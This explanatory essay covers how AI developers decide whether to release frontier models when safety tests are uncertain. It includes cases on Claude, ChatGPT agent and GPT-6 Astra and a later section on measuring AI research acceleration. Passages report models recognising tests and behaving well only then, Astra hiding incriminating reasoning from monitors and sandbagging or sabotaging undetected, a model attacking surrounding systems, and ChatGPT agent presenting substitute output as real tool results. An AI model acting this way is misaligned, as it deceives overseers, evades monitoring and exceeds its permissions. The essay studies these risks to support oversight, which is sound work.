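| Invented test results | Dangerous models with these results, out of 1,000 | Safe models with these results, out of 1,000 | Probability of danger | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 100 | 900 | 10% | Restrict |
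| One clean result | 10 | 720 | 1.4% | Restrict |
| Two independent clean results | 1 | 576 | 0.2% | Release |
| One clean result, then an alarm | 9 | 144 | 5.9% | Restrict |
| One alarm | 90 | 180 | 33% | Restrict |

When one safety test flags a model as dangerous, the model is still more likely to be safe than dangerous. A clean result does not cancel out that warning, although a company might be tempted to give the two results equal weight.

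How much a second test adds depends on whether it is independent of the first. Suppose the ten dangerous models passed because the testers lacked a tool that attackers would have. If the testers repeat the test without that tool, all ten will probably pass again. The safe models will mostly pass again too, so the probability that a passing model is dangerous will stay near 1.4 per cent. A test with a different team, method or tools is more likely to provide new information.

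Kaur uses the same rule to calculate how many prompts a test needs. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, a clean result has to reduce the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 100. This takes 915 prompts if an unsafe model fails 1 per cent of the time and a safe one fails half as often. If the unsafe model fails 1 time in 10,000, it takes about 92,000.

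In practice, AI companies mostly express acceptable risk through capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says these thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect outside factors that affect how likely it is, such as who might attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes basing thresholds for biological and cyber misuse on expected harm, given how a company plans to release the model. That would bring thresholds closer to weighing the possible consequences of a release decision, though the paper acknowledges gaps in the data.

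### When more testing is worth the delay

More testing is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision and the expected benefit outweighs the resources and delay involved. In the invented example, 730 of the 1,000 models pass the first test. If each needless restriction counts as a loss of one unit, restricting all 730 means a loss of 720 units, because 720 of them are safe.

With a second independent test, the company would release the 577 models that pass again. One of these would be dangerous, for a loss of 99 units. The company would also needlessly restrict 144 safe models, for a loss of 144 units. The total loss would fall from 720 units to 243, or by about 0.65 units per model. The company should therefore run the second test if testing and delaying a model would together cause less than about two-thirds of the loss from needlessly restricting it. A repeat test that the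 same models would pass would not reduce the loss.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) shows how a company can build this question into its process. In a worked example about a fictional robot maker, the analysts replaced the go/no-go decision with an earlier one about whether to keep investing in safety controls and evidence. They noted that the company could reverse a decision to stop this work. A company that releases a model's weights cannot take them back, so it has a strong reason to test more beforehand.

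If there are several doubts, the developer has to choose which to investigate first. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests ranking them by how likely each is to be justified, how much it would weaken the argument for safety, and how much work it would take to resolve. By this standard, the developer should do an easy check on a doubt that could overturn the decision before putting a lot of work into refining an already precise score.

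Statistical stopping rules can save time on individual tests. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a program from the UK AI Security Institute that keeps testing until the uncertainty about a score is smaller than a limit the tester sets. In nine trial settings, it would have cut the number of test runs by 57 to 97 per cent without changing the overall conclusions.

The program multiplies the calculated uncertainty by five when a model's estimated success rate on a task is below 1 per cent, because one rare success may reveal a dangerous ability. The calculation covers only the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of runs, so it cannot show whether the testers used poor prompts or chose the wrong task.

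### Fixing the rules before the results

People who want to launch a model can find reasons to keep testing after a bad result and to stop after a good one. In another invented example, a test catches a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time. If the testers run five independent versions of the test and clear the model when any one of them finds no danger, they will clear 41 per cent of dangerous models, even though each version alone would miss only 10 per cent.

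A company can reduce this problem by writing down the threshold, the number of trials and the consequences of each result before testing starts. Kaur recommends registering the decision criteria in advance, and *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises experts to agree on capability thresholds when they design a test, so they don't debate them during the evaluation. The paper also recommends testing at difficulty levels near the threshold, so developers can see a model approaching it.

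Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a practice called a safety buffer. Developers choose test scores that would show a model is still a certain amount of computing power or number of months of progress away from a dangerous capability. This gives them time to prepare safeguards. A buffer also makes it less important to know exactly when a model crosses the capability threshold, which is hard to determine when the threshold is defined with vague words such as "meaningfully".

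OpenAI sets warning scores in advance but makes the final judgement on all the available evidence, including how reliable the tests were. This flexibility is sensible when a test turns out to be faulty, but it also lets a company explain away an unwelcome score.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is an example of using unplanned evidence openly. Their registered main measure was completion of the core tasks, and they found no significant benefit from AI on it. They then combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Because they reported which analysis they had planned, readers can give the later one less weight. A cautious company could delay a release because of an unplanned finding like this one, but not use it to excuse a failed test.

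### When models recognise tests

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in tests as it would in real use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the importance of this assumption with a hypothetical coding assistant that has an even chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned assistant inserted security flaws in 1 per cent of tasks, 1,000 clean tests would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. If it could always recognise a test and behaved well only during tests, the same 1,000 tests would leave the odds even.

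Making tests realistic can restore much of their value. Kovařík and colleagues also consider a misaligned assistant that cannot tell tests from real use and wants to cause as much harm as possible after release. In their simplest version, its best strategy is to insert flaws in about 1 in 1,000 tasks, which gives it a 37 per cent chance of passing. If it passes, it inserts about ten flaws in 10,000 real tasks. The tests would catch most such models and limit the damage from the rest.

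A second clean result can also be worthless if some dangerous models recognise the tests. Suppose half of the 100 dangerous models in the invented group of 1,000 recognise every test and always pass. The probability that a model is dangerous after one clean result is then 7.1 per cent instead of 1.4. After two clean results it rises slightly to 8.1 per cent, because the models that recognise tests pass more reliably than the safe ones do.

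Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to say it was in a test. The model then became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews a study in which the size and even the direction of such effects varied between models. Decision-makers therefore have no standard rule for how far to discount a clean result.

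A model's silence about being tested is also weak evidence that it didn't recognise the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* examined six open models and found internal activity that helped distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses to test prompts contained no sign that the model knew it was being tested. The internal signal barely predicted which responses would mention a test.

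A low recognition score may mean that the testers asked the wrong questions. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen to reveal awareness in one model could work little better than chance on another. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the testers measured.

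When a model may be deliberately underperforming, OpenAI's framework calls for a testing method that overcomes the problem or for a cautiously high estimate of the model's true ability.

### Are the probabilities too subjective?

Critics can reasonably object that nobody knows the probability that a new model is dangerous, or how much worse a catastrophe would be than a delay. Experts' estimates can be badly wrong. Before the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 6.6 and 5.2 per cent did. Using a formula could make such guesses look more reliable than they are, and a company could choose its inputs to get the answer it wants.

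But a company that refuses to state these numbers still acts as if it had chosen them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers implicitly set a level of acceptable risk when they choose safeguards, and that most outsiders cannot see how they do so. Kovařík and colleagues add that stating assumptions explicitly makes unrealistic ones easier to notice, though they warn against trusting a simple model's results where its assumptions don't hold.

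Decision-makers also don't need exact numbers. In the invented example, two independent clean results justify release for any starting probability up to about 39 per cent, so experts who began at 5 and 30 per cent could agree. One clean result is enough only if the starting probability is below about 7 per cent, so the same experts would disagree and have good reason to test again.

How much worse a harmful release would be than a needless restriction can matter more than the starting probability. With a starting probability of 10 per cent, two clean results justify release only if a harmful release would be less than 576 times as bad as a needless restriction. Many people would choose a much higher ratio for a model that could help cause a pandemic. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally set the acceptable level of risk through a democratic process, as US aviation authorities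 do when they limit catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. Until regulators do so for AI, the researchers want developers to consult the public and publish the level they have chosen.

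## Treating a model as dangerous when testers cannot rule it out

A developer that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can act as though it has. This practice, known as precautionary classification, allows a company to release a model before anyone has settled how dangerous it is. It has four steps:

1. The developer tests the model, and the results neither show that it has crossed the threshold nor rule this out.
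2. The developer applies the safeguards that its framework requires above the threshold.
3. It releases the model with those safeguards.
4. It continues to assess the model, and may relax the safeguards if it finds that the model is below the threshold after all.

The developer also needs good evidence that the model is below the next threshold up, because safeguards built for one level of danger may be too weak for a higher one.

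Precaution is easier to justify when the safeguards are narrow. In the earlier example, restricting a model was the better choice if it had more than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. Safeguards that block only a few kinds of request might prevent a tenth as much legitimate use as a full restriction. If they also prevented the harm, they would be worth applying when the chance of danger was above about 0.1 per cent. The case for precaution therefore depends heavily on whether the safeguards work and how much legitimate use they block.

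### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic first released a model this way in May 2025. At the time, it grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and all its earlier models had run under the baseline, ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 unless the company had found that a model was sufficiently far below that threshold.

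The most direct evidence about Claude Opus 4 came from an uplift trial described in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans on the key steps. The control group scored 25 per cent on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42 per cent and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent, each plus or minus 11 to 13 points. Every participant made critical errors.

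Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if Claude multiplied the control group's score by 2.8 or less, and significantly higher if it multiplied the score by 5 or more. Opus 4's figure was 2.53, which was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided that it was too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold. This was reasonable for such a small trial, because the figure would have been 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22.5 per cent instead of 25.

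The upper level made less sense. Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that five times the control group's score would be 125 per cent. If scores could not exceed 100 per cent, the highest possible multiple was 4, so no result could have reached the level that Anthropic associated with significant risk.

The other tests gave mixed results.

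| Test | Levels for comparison | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 2.8 or less acceptable; 5 or more significant added risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out the threshold; above 0.80 indicates it | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 0.720 | 0.635 |
| Questions about biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
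| DNA designs that evade screening | A complete, workable design for at least one pathogen | None | None |
| Conversations with Deloitte's biosecurity experts | No fixed level | Substantially more risk in parts of the process | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |

Opus 4 exceeded the upper level on one virology task but did slightly worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on the weapons questions. Another virology test was no longer informative because even Sonnet 3.7 scored above the human experts.

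Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 because its overall results looked much like those of Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already cleared. Deloitte's experts found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Opus 4, and its uplift figure was close to Sonnet 3.7's 1.53. But the evidence separated Sonnet 4 from Opus 4 less clearly than their classifications suggest. Both of Sonnet 4's virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rule called for more evaluation. The uplift trial also used an early copy of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released version. The trial could not firmly exclude an uplift figure of 2.8 for Sonnet 4, since a control average of 15 per cent, which is within the margin of error, would have produced it. Anthropic planned more tests but did not expect them to change its decision.

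Anthropic could act on its doubts about Opus 4 because it had prepared. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 to use stronger safeguards on its next top model, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. The most important were classifiers that blocked detailed help with biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, which reliably defeat a system's safeguards, and tightened the security of the model's weights. For example, it limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, which would give it time to notice a theft.

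The policy also required Anthropic to show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, which covered models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. The evidence on this was clearer. All the models tested scored below the rule-out level on four of six computational biology tasks, and an outside expert found Opus 4 about as capable as Sonnet 3.7.

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological testing of eight developers and found Anthropic's decision largely justified. They did not think existing tests gave strong evidence that AI could help amateurs develop biological weapons, but the tests made the danger plausible and did not rule it out.

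### ChatGPT agent and gradual progress

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was the company's High threshold. The *ChatGPT agent* system card explains that OpenAI applied the High safeguards anyway because earlier models were already on the edge of the threshold, and its models had been improving in small steps that could together move one past it.

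This argument addresses a weakness in comparing each model only with the one before. A developer could approve every release because it was only slightly more capable than the last, and never reach one that seemed to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic recognised the same problem in one of its biology tests for Opus 4 and declined to treat the result as strong evidence of safety.

The agent's test results were mixed. It correctly answered four of ten hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. It did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments, and it scored below the median expert at finding errors in laboratory protocols. When it could not run a biological design tool, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's results.

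OpenAI had less direct evidence than Anthropic. Of the seven developers covered in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic is listed as having run a controlled trial. OpenAI instead asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with the agent and rate how much it would help people with different levels of skill. AI Lab Watch complained in *ChatGPT Agent* that it was unclear what results OpenAI would have found concerning.

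OpenAI's Boaz Barak said in Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) that releasing ChatGPT Agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". NTI's *Risky Business* held up the classification as a model for other developers. AI Lab Watch agreed that the agent might be dangerous but thought the same of o3, which OpenAI had released in April. o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI had not explained why it thought o3 gave no meaningful uplift. The criticism points to a gap in the method, since the company itself still decides when it has ruled out danger.

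OpenAI soon made the same decision about the reasoning version of GPT-5, its next major model, and used almost the same wording in the *GPT-5* system card. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it has since strengthened its safeguards against cyberattacks with each launch. For GPT-5.6, for instance, it added classifiers that look for signs of abuse in the model's internal activity.

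Google DeepMind builds in a safety buffer with early-warning alerts, which go off when test scores suggest that a model is approaching a threshold. In 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert level for help with cyberattacks. It did not treat the model as having crossed the threshold, but it thought a later version might do so within months and accelerated its work on safeguards. Precautionary classification requires safeguards to be ready already, while an alert gives a developer time to build them.

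### GPT-6 Astra

With Astra, OpenAI began with doubt and reached a firm answer within a month. On 7 August 2026, it announced in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold in either of two ways:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
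- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, so the precautions in August applied to the company's own staff and computers. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, isolated its testing environments, and monitored the model's reasoning and actions wherever it could act on its own. The company did not restart one large training run until 28 August, after it had put new requirements in place.

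On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

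This evidence was much more direct than the evidence in the biological cases. Researchers can let a model attack real software on a computer they control and see whether the attack works. Because they cannot let a model help someone make a dangerous virus, they have to infer that ability from plans, questions and partial tasks.

OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards for two dangers: people misusing the model, and the model taking harmful, unauthorised actions. To prevent misuse, it trained Astra to refuse more reliably, applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky, and initially restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It added monitors that can stop a task to guard against unauthorised actions. OpenAI also tested whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard problem, as its models had done in the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6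 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra in none.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing that it was Critical. The release looks less hasty because OpenAI had been strengthening safeguards in the preceding weeks in case Astra met the threshold. It is harder to judge whether those safeguards were strong enough. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Astra did not refuse the remaining requests, roughly 1 in 12, so catching them depended on the classifiers and monitors.

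The monitors had also become less reliable in one respect. They work partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI replied that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was otherwise less likely than Sol to break safety rules. That is some reassurance about ordinary use, but it relies on the alignment tests, whose possible errors the monitors were meant to guard against.

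### Claude Fable 5.1

On the day OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 was below the higher of its two biological thresholds but still added safeguards. That threshold is for models that could replace rare weapons specialists.

One exercise suggested that the model could partly replace specialists. Anthropic paired five biologists with experts in using AI, and each team spent 16 hours planning how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best non-specialist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic agreed that non-specialists had largely closed the gap with specialists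 in this exercise.

Anthropic put more weight on weaknesses that experts saw in other tests. The model rarely produced new ideas, and it revised its optimistic plans only when someone challenged them. It also sometimes misrepresented published findings and proposed laboratory work that did not fit the limits it had been given. Only a specialist would notice many of these errors, so a team without one might follow the model's advice and fail.

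Anthropic was even less sure about the predecessor, Fable 5. The *Claude Fable 5* system card calls the decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". For both models, Anthropic restricted some advanced biology research that it left open to users of less capable models. It had put Opus 4 in the higher class because it was in doubt, but it classified Fable 5.1 by its best judgement and used extra safeguards in case it was wrong. Both approaches may protect users equally well, but a company that classifies a model below the threshold can choose which extra safeguards to add and does not have to meet the full standard for the higher level.

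The wording of the threshold also mattered. Until May 2026, it covered models that could "significantly help" people develop new weapons. Anthropic then changed this to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, saying the new wording better tracked the danger it was concerned about. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its models might significantly help such people without meeting the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to treat those models as having crossed the threshold.

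The outside assessment *Review of the CB risk determination* also found no sign that Anthropic had asked an independent organisation to check its biological and chemical risk assessment before release, although the company had done so for other risks. Such a check would be most useful when a judgement rests on a few experts' impressions.

### Missing and faulty safeguards

Precautionary classification works only if a developer has suitable safeguards or can build them in time. Anthropic had prepared its safeguards for Opus 4, while OpenAI had to delay parts of Astra's development and release. For its highest threshold for automated AI research, however, Anthropic had not yet worked out detailed safeguards in 2025. A company without suitable safeguards would have to withhold a model it classified as dangerous, perhaps for a long time, which gives it a strong incentive to conclude that the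 model is below the threshold.

Once a company has classified a model as dangerous, its argument for release depends on the safeguards. AI Lab Watch noted that ChatGPT agent was the first OpenAI system whose release depended on them. In OpenAI's tests, the model's training prevented harmful answers to 88 per cent of prompts in one set and 97 per cent in another, and a separate monitor scored 84 per cent on a third. AI Lab Watch called these safeguards moderately robust but expected skilled attackers to get past them more often. It doubted that banning users would help, because they could open new accounts. It also could not tell whether OpenAI thought it had met its own High standard for security.

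Safeguards can also fail in places that nobody is testing. When Anthropic introduced its biological classifiers in May 2025, a setting meant for internal use switched them off for the contractors who rate and test its models. According to The Next Web, the fault lasted until April 2026 and affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The same setting turned off the record-keeping that would have revealed the problem. Many of the firms that supplied the contractors did not screen them well enough to stop even the less skilled attackers Anthropic was concerned about.

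For almost a year, a large group of people used models without the main safeguard that justified their release, even though Anthropic was treating those models as dangerous. Anthropic later had a model search the exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 conversations. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the model. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased the real danger, but it now thinks other faults of this kind are more likely to exist.

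### The cost to legitimate users

Precautions also burden legitimate users needlessly if the model was safe all along. Anthropic called false alarms inevitable when it introduced the ASL-3 classifiers, though it expected them to affect only a narrow range of requests. Biologists and security professionals are likely to be affected most, since their legitimate work most resembles misuse.

OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, especially when the model works on its own for a long time. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that people using ChatGPT may be able to review a flagged action and continue. The task stops for businesses that connect their own software to the model. OpenAI acknowledged that it expected more disruption at launch than it wanted in the long run.

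Developers start with strict safeguards and relax them selectively. Anthropic lets vetted organisations apply for exemptions from some of its biological classifiers, and can withdraw an exemption if it suspects misuse. OpenAI plans to widen access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities for defensive work. Safeguards can also become more accurate with use. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, although they still blocked more than those on the less capable Claude Opus 5.

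### Leaving the question open

A developer that has already applied the safeguards has less reason to find out whether the model needed them. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it committed to continuing the assessment and said it might return the model to ASL-2. Sixteen months later, it wrote in a system card that it was still "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passed the same kind of threshold, and that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having done so. In the card's summary, however, it stated without this reservation that the latest model had the capability. Readers cannot tell how far that statement rests on new evidence rather than on the habit of caution.

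How much uplift a model provides still matters after its release. Safeguards that are adequate for a small uplift may be too weak for a large one, and if there is no uplift, legitimate users face unnecessary refusals. The answer could also help other developers, particularly those considering whether to publish a model's weights.

Developers reply that they cannot wait for certainty. Anthropic argued in 2025 that assessments take longer as models approach a threshold. Its *Activating ASL3 protections* added that acting early let the company test and improve its safeguards before it needed them. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, chief scientist Jared Kaplan said the company was not certain Opus 4 posed a severe risk but had not ruled it out. Anthropic had also funded longer studies of how far a lack of laboratory skill limits what people can do with AI's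 help.

Later evidence supports Anthropic's decision not to wait for a conclusive biological result before releasing Opus 4. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues still could not rule out a doubling of novices' success. Ho and Berg had warned that even laboratory trials might overstate the danger by supplying equipment that an attacker would have to obtain, or understate it by giving participants too little time. If Anthropic had waited, it might have had to hold the model back indefinitely.

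Because it is hard to determine whether a model is dangerous, a developer can reasonably release it with safeguards before finding out, but the difficulty doesn't justify ending the investigation. The developer could commit to publishing a follow-up assessment by a fixed date, including what it had tried if the result was still unclear. Users and outside experts would then know whether a safeguard remained because of new evidence or because nobody had checked again.

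## Deciding by argument when no test can settle the question

A rule-out test is useful only while models still fail it. Once they pass, a developer that believes a model is below a capability threshold has to argue from weaker evidence, such as staff opinion, trends across models and experience of using them. Anthropic reached this point with its threshold for automated AI research. A model that accelerates AI research could bring every other dangerous capability closer before anyone has built safeguards for it. Blocking requests from the public would not help much, since the company itself would be doing the research.

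### Staff surveys in place of tests

In March 2025, Anthropic divided its AI research threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up the improvement of models. If a model reached the lower level, Anthropic would have to write an affirmative case identifying the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

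When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it already found the lower level hard to rule out. It surveyed 18 employees, and none thought the model could do an entry-level researcher's whole job. None of the 16 employees surveyed about Opus 4.6 thought that model could either.

Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 employees at random, their unanimity would have been consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with up to about 17 per cent of its staff disagreeing. A larger sample would have reduced this uncertainty, but the employees would still have had to imagine how the model would do in a job that nobody had given it, and they would still have worked for the company that wanted to release it. Giving the model a junior researcher's projects for a month would have been a slow but more direct test.

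On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. It conceded that the threshold was becoming harder to rule out confidently, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### Sabotage risk reports

Anthropic responded by writing much of the argument that the higher classification would have required, without applying that classification to the model. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. These reports assess whether a misaligned model could do lasting damage from inside an organisation that relies on it, for instance by skewing safety research or hiding flaws in code.

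Anthropic had piloted the format on the models it was offering in summer 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". An internal team and METR, an independent evaluator, each reviewed the report. METR (2025) received the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

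METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the report on Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, although more analysis would have helped in places. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first to cover the whole company, had argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support that conclusion, even though Anthropic had also given METR unpublished material, including some results of its internal monitoring for signs that research was accelerating.

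A sabotage report covers only some of the risks the threshold was meant to address. Even a perfectly obedient model could speed up AI research so much that no one has time to prepare for the results.

### A new definition

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the entry-level researcher from the definition. The new threshold was an AI system that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. In April, after readers pointed out an ambiguity, Anthropic clarified that it meant twice the progress in overall AI capabilities, rather than twice the output of each researcher.

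By July, Anthropic had set out two ways to meet the threshold. The first was for models to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second was for the company to "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate, if automated research was plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seemed likely to bring further acceleration. The normal rate is the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

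Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate of progress, one year would bring two years' worth of these gains, or an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity might produce a much smaller gain, because twice as much research work does not necessarily produce twice the results.

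Conventional tests were becoming inadequate for outside evaluators too. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgment partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were also getting harder to measure.

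Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered the models the company was using on 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. On a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic judged that the threshold had not been reached and that the overall risk from automated research was low. But a news report carried by the trading platform Webull noted that the company was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

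The public version of the August report also sounded less hesitant than the private one, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

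### METR's estimate and Anthropic's change of position

METR then made its own measurement. Between 12 August and 29 October, a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models for the work.

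METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The estimate relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. The drop may mean that the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'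 are.

METR also had to work out what caused the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. They tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The interval runs from well below 2 to well above it, so whether these figures meet the threshold depends on who has the burden of proof, which Anthropic's policy does not specify. In 2025, when the company had the same kind of doubt about biological weapons, it treated Opus 4 as though it had crossed that threshold. It did not do this with the research threshold in August, although it considered a doubling plausible.

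The choice of baseline adds to the doubt. The policy calls for a comparison to progress made with little help from AI, but AI may already have contributed to Anthropic's research during METR's baseline period. If it did, the acceleration over purely human research is larger than METR's figure.

In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning.

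Four days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and again did not treat the threshold as met. Mowshowitz had accepted the company's judgement about biological risk on the same model, but he objected strongly to this one because of METR's figures. Yet on 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public in the United States, that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models.

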